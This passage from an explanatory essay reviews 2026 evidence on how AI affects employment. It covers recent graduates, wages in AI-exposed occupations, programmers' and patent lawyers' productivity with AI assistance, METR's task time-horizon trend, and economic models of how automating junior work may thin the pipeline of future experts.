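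Quarterly averages could hide trouble among people who had just left college, so Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June, July and August, when unemployment among young graduates usually runs nearly two percentage points above the rest of the year. They thought 2026 might be the first summer in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Using the Current Population Survey, they compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with graduates of the same age in the previous four summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. They found no significant rise in unemployment in any comparison. Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added almost two points to the rate, but the 2026 increase was still not significant. Across occupations, they found some sign that unemployment was higher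 where remote work was more available.

This contradicts the payroll study less directly than it seems to. Fairlie and Wu's survey has the same small samples of young people, and unemployment figures miss graduates who settle for other work. A graduate who can't find a programming job and takes one in a warehouse counts as employed. In the ADP records, young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew almost enough to offset the decline in more exposed ones. The New York Fed's figure for graduates in jobs that don't usually require a degree should include some of the graduates who settled. It rose from the 41.5 percent that Quartz reported for the first quarter of 2026 to 42.5 percent in the third, while unemployment fell. More graduates may have been settling for such jobs, though the increase only returned the figure to its level at the end of 2025, and it does not show whether AI was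 the reason.

Although Sam Altman was optimistic about entry-level workers at the Hard Fork event, he admitted in May 2026 that he had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level jobs by then. Fairlie and Wu contrast this remark with Amodei's forecast.

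## Experienced workers in 2026, and how their successors will be trained

The payroll records through June 2026 show no shortfall in jobs for older workers in occupations exposed to AI. This is evidence against mass layoffs among them, but testing Danielle Li's worry about the experience premium requires wage data.

### Pay in exposed occupations

In February 2026, Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, published a test of this kind, *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*. Since fall 2022, employment had grown about 2.5 percent nationally but had fallen 1 percent in the tenth of industries most exposed to AI, and 5 percent in computer systems design. Wages, however, rose 8.5 percent in the most exposed industries and 16.7 percent in computer systems design, compared with 7.5 percent nationwide. They should have lagged if AI were simply replacing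 workers there.

Davis suspected that experience explained it. For 205 occupations, he calculated the experience premium, which is the percentage difference between what beginners and experienced workers earn, using Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates. The median premium was 40 percent, but premiums were under 10 percent for fast-food cooks and ticket agents and over 100 percent for lawyers and credit analysts. Davis treats a high premium as a sign that a job depends on tacit knowledge. The most exposed occupations tend to have high premiums, so their experienced workers would have a lot to lose if Li is right.

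Davis then estimated how wage growth since 2022 varied with AI exposure, letting the answer depend on the premium.

| Experience premium in the occupation | Difference in wage growth when AI exposure is one standard deviation higher |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.28 percentage points |
| 40% (the median) | −0.05 points, indistinguishable from zero |
| 90th percentile of occupations | about +0.2 points |

In a straight-line fit to these figures, AI exposure is associated with faster wage growth once the experience premium passes about 50 percent. Wages grew more slowly in exposed jobs where experience had added little to pay. Davis reasons that AI can replace both beginners and experienced workers in such jobs. He doesn't break employment down by premium, so it isn't clear whether these occupations also lost jobs.

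Davis concludes that the return to experience is rising in exposed occupations, the reverse of what the second argument predicts. But the study tracks occupations rather than individual workers, and an occupation's average pay rises when it takes on fewer beginners. Suppose an occupation has 20 beginners earning $20 an hour and 80 experienced workers earning $40, for an average of $36. If employers halve the number of beginners, the average rises to $37.78, almost 5 percent, without anyone getting a raise. If the experienced workers earned only $22, the same change would raise the average by less than 1 percent. The hiring slowdown could therefore produce some of Davis's pattern by itself. The study doesn't compare the experience premium before and after 2022, which would be a better test.

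### Programmers

The second argument also depends on AI helping beginners more than experienced workers. It did in the customer support study, but a much larger study of programmers found the opposite. For *Who is using AI to code?*, published in Science in January 2026, Daniotti and colleagues built software to recognize AI-written code. They trained it on functions (short, self-contained blocks of code) that people wrote in 2018, before capable AI coding models existed, and on AI-written counterparts. One language model described each human-written function in English, and a second wrote new code from the description.

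Daniotti and colleagues ran this detector on 5 million Python functions written from 2019 to 2024 in open-source projects on GitHub. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 29 percent of American developers' functions. They then compared each American developer's output across quarters and found that going from no AI use to 29 percent was associated with a 3.6 percent increase in contributions.

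Experienced developers accounted for all of the increase in contributions. Theirs rose 6.2 percent, while early-career developers showed no statistically significant gain. Yet the least experienced developers used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for the most experienced. Experienced developers also tried more new combinations of software libraries.

Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and catch its mistakes. That might also explain the difference from customer support. A support worker can often tell at a glance whether a suggested reply makes sense, while faulty code may look fine until it runs.

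These results are less reliable than the study's size suggests. Nobody assigned the developers to use AI, and people may use it more in quarters when they are busy anyway. The study counts contributions without measuring their quality, and it uses years on GitHub as its measure of experience, as the Italian studies did.

Brad Lightcap predicted that long-serving workers would suffer because they weren't adopting the tools. In these figures, experienced programmers did use AI less, but they got more out of it.

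### Patent lawyers, with AI and without it

Both of these studies measured workers' output while they had AI available. A trial with patent lawyers also tested them without it. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. A random two-thirds got an AI drafting assistant that Google had not yet released. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ tackles Gen Z’s AI paradox* that the lawyers drafted patents from simulated inventors' notes after 10 days and again after 90. Attorneys at an independent firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI.

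Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, found that the assistant raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations at 10 days and 0.38 at 90. Juniors (lawyers with less than seven years in practice) gained more than seniors, according to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026). So far this evidence supports the second argument, and it comes from highly skilled work.

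At 90 days everyone also reviewed and marked up a patent without AI. Seniors who had used the assistant for those three months did 0.45 standard deviations better than seniors who hadn't. Juniors who had used it did no better on average, though their scores were more spread out in both directions. Autor told Fortune that AI was a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer," because only people who already knew the work well improved their underlying skills. He warned young professionals about "the illusion of competence." Juniors who produce better drafts with AI could easily think their own skills have improved.

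Only 24 juniors took the unaided test, and 7 of those had gone without AI, so the trial could have missed a fair-sized gain or loss for juniors. Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished every stage. Google ran the trial, paid its direct costs and employs all six of Autor's coauthors, but this finding would hardly help the company promote its product.

The effect on pay depends largely on which skill employers need. If they mainly want drafts, a junior with the AI assistant can replace a senior more easily than before, so the pay premium for seniority should shrink. But if someone still has to check the drafts, seniors have become better at checking, which is the scarcer skill.

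### Why the threat to experienced workers may still be ahead

Li returned to the subject in the Financial Times in 2026, examining, according to MIT News, the risk to highly skilled workers whose expertise becomes training data for AI systems. The customer support tool was an early example of training AI on workers' expertise, which has since spread well beyond call centers. CBS News' *AI is being taught how to do your job* (2026) described teaching AI to do all kinds of jobs as a booming industry.

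Li advised workers to build abilities that complement AI, or to use AI to sell their expertise more widely. She also called for clearer rights over the data that people's work generates, and for compensation. Without such rights, an employer may pay an expert once for a skill it can then use indefinitely.

AI is also taking on longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

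The wage and programming data can't rule out a later loss for experienced workers. The programming study ends in 2024, and most of the period Davis studied also came before models could handle tasks longer than about an hour. Firms mostly give beginners short, self-contained tasks. Autor and Thompson's reasoning implies that experienced workers should do well while AI takes over only these easier tasks, whether or not it later learns the rest of what those workers know. Wages are also slow to show a loss, since employers rarely cut current employees' pay.

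The trend looks robust. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

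It is much less clear that the trend carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own internal AI use. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At METR's pace, a factor of 33 is a delay of about 18 months. Naam argues that the delay is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

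Models are also weak at judgment, which is a large part of what experienced people are paid for. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But some newer models now produce evaluation designs that METR calls borderline above its bar, whereas a year ago models' designs were clearly below it.

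Long experience may not protect people whose expertise is mostly analysis. Jason Furman was a junior staffer at the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Clinton and chaired it under President Obama. In a November post, *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) estimated that AI under senior direction could do 95 percent of the junior job, which was mainly short analyses, memos and drafts, but not the chair's job, which was mostly meetings, testimony and briefing the president.

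Furman thinks the kind of work matters more than rank. Some of the council's senior economists have decades of experience but also spend their days writing analysis on a computer. Furman considers them more replaceable than juniors at the National Economic Council, who run meetings and build coalitions. He believes about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's 35 did. This is an insider's opinion, and many former colleagues disliked an earlier version of it. The objection in Irwin (2026), *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, was that policymakers could come to depend too heavily on AI.

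### Where the next experts come from

Furman also asked what would happen to people who learn by doing the work that AI takes over. His own junior job led to his becoming chair two decades later.

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, argues in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along* (2026) that firms paid for such jobs mainly to train their future senior staff. At a law firm, for example, a partner had to check a first-year lawyer's documents and often have them redone, but the firm was training a future partner, and the junior's work helped offset the cost. Once AI does that work more cheaply, the firm has to bear more of the training cost. It may decide not to, particularly if a competitor can hire the trained lawyer away.

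Harker doubts that AI started the fall in junior hiring, and puts more weight on interest rates. His argument about training doesn't depend on the cause, because people whom firms never hired as beginners won't become those firms' experts.

There is some evidence that technology can interrupt training in this way. Harker cites the researcher Matt Beane, who observed years before ChatGPT that surgical robots were reducing the time trainee surgeons spent on the operations they learned from. The change so far is small in Furman's profession. *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026) used language models to analyze the acknowledgments of 11,718 working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The share thanking a research assistant fell from 40 percent before ChatGPT to 37 percent after. Authors who published in both periods thanked assistants three to five percentage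 points less often after ChatGPT.

Even that decline may not be due to AI. Apart from a small series on methods, it did not occur where authors disclosed using AI. Acknowledgments also reflect customs about whom to thank, and papers come out long after the research, so they may not yet reflect the effects of the newest tools.

Nobody can yet observe the shortage of experts. A lawyer who would have started in 2023 would not have reached seven years in practice, the threshold for a senior in Autor's trial, until 2030. Economists have instead used models to work out what would follow from a set of assumptions about careers.

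Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026), in *Immiserizing Automation*, model an economy where early jobs lead to more productive ones. Automating junior tasks moves a career's earnings to later in life, which makes the career less attractive to someone choosing it at 22. Suppose a career pays 50 in its first half and 100 in its second, and young people value later pay at half its amount, so the career is worth 100 to them. If automation changes the pay to 20 and 140, total earnings rise from 150 to 160, but the career is now worth only 90 to them. Fewer people enter, and experienced workers become scarcer. When automation saves firms only a little money, the loss of experienced workers outweighs the saving, and the economy produces less in the long run.

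The problem is still hard to fix. In their model, the path to the poorer economy is Pareto efficient, meaning that no policy could make some people better off without making others worse off. People alive during the change gain from the cheaper technology, while later generations end up poorer.

In Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, workers also gain skill from the tasks they perform. Cheaper automation makes people better off if they are already learning a lot at work, partly because they learn more. If they are learning little at the start, cheaper automation can push the economy into what Afrouzi and colleagues call a "human-capital trap." The best policy in this model includes a tax on the profits from automation.

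In *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, Gaur (2026) used LinkedIn profiles to trace how young Americans move into better-paid and less routine occupations during their first ten years of work, and fitted a model to those moves. The profiles are evidence of how careers normally develop, and Gaur used the model to estimate the effects of automation.

In that model, automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the career ladder. If fewer people work as financial analysts, for instance, fewer gain the skills to become financial managers. Managers then cost more, which gives firms a stronger reason to automate their work too. A shortage of successors could therefore raise experienced workers' pay for a while but later put their jobs at greater risk. Gaur also finds that young people can respond by starting in other occupations, which reduces the effect on relative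 wages.
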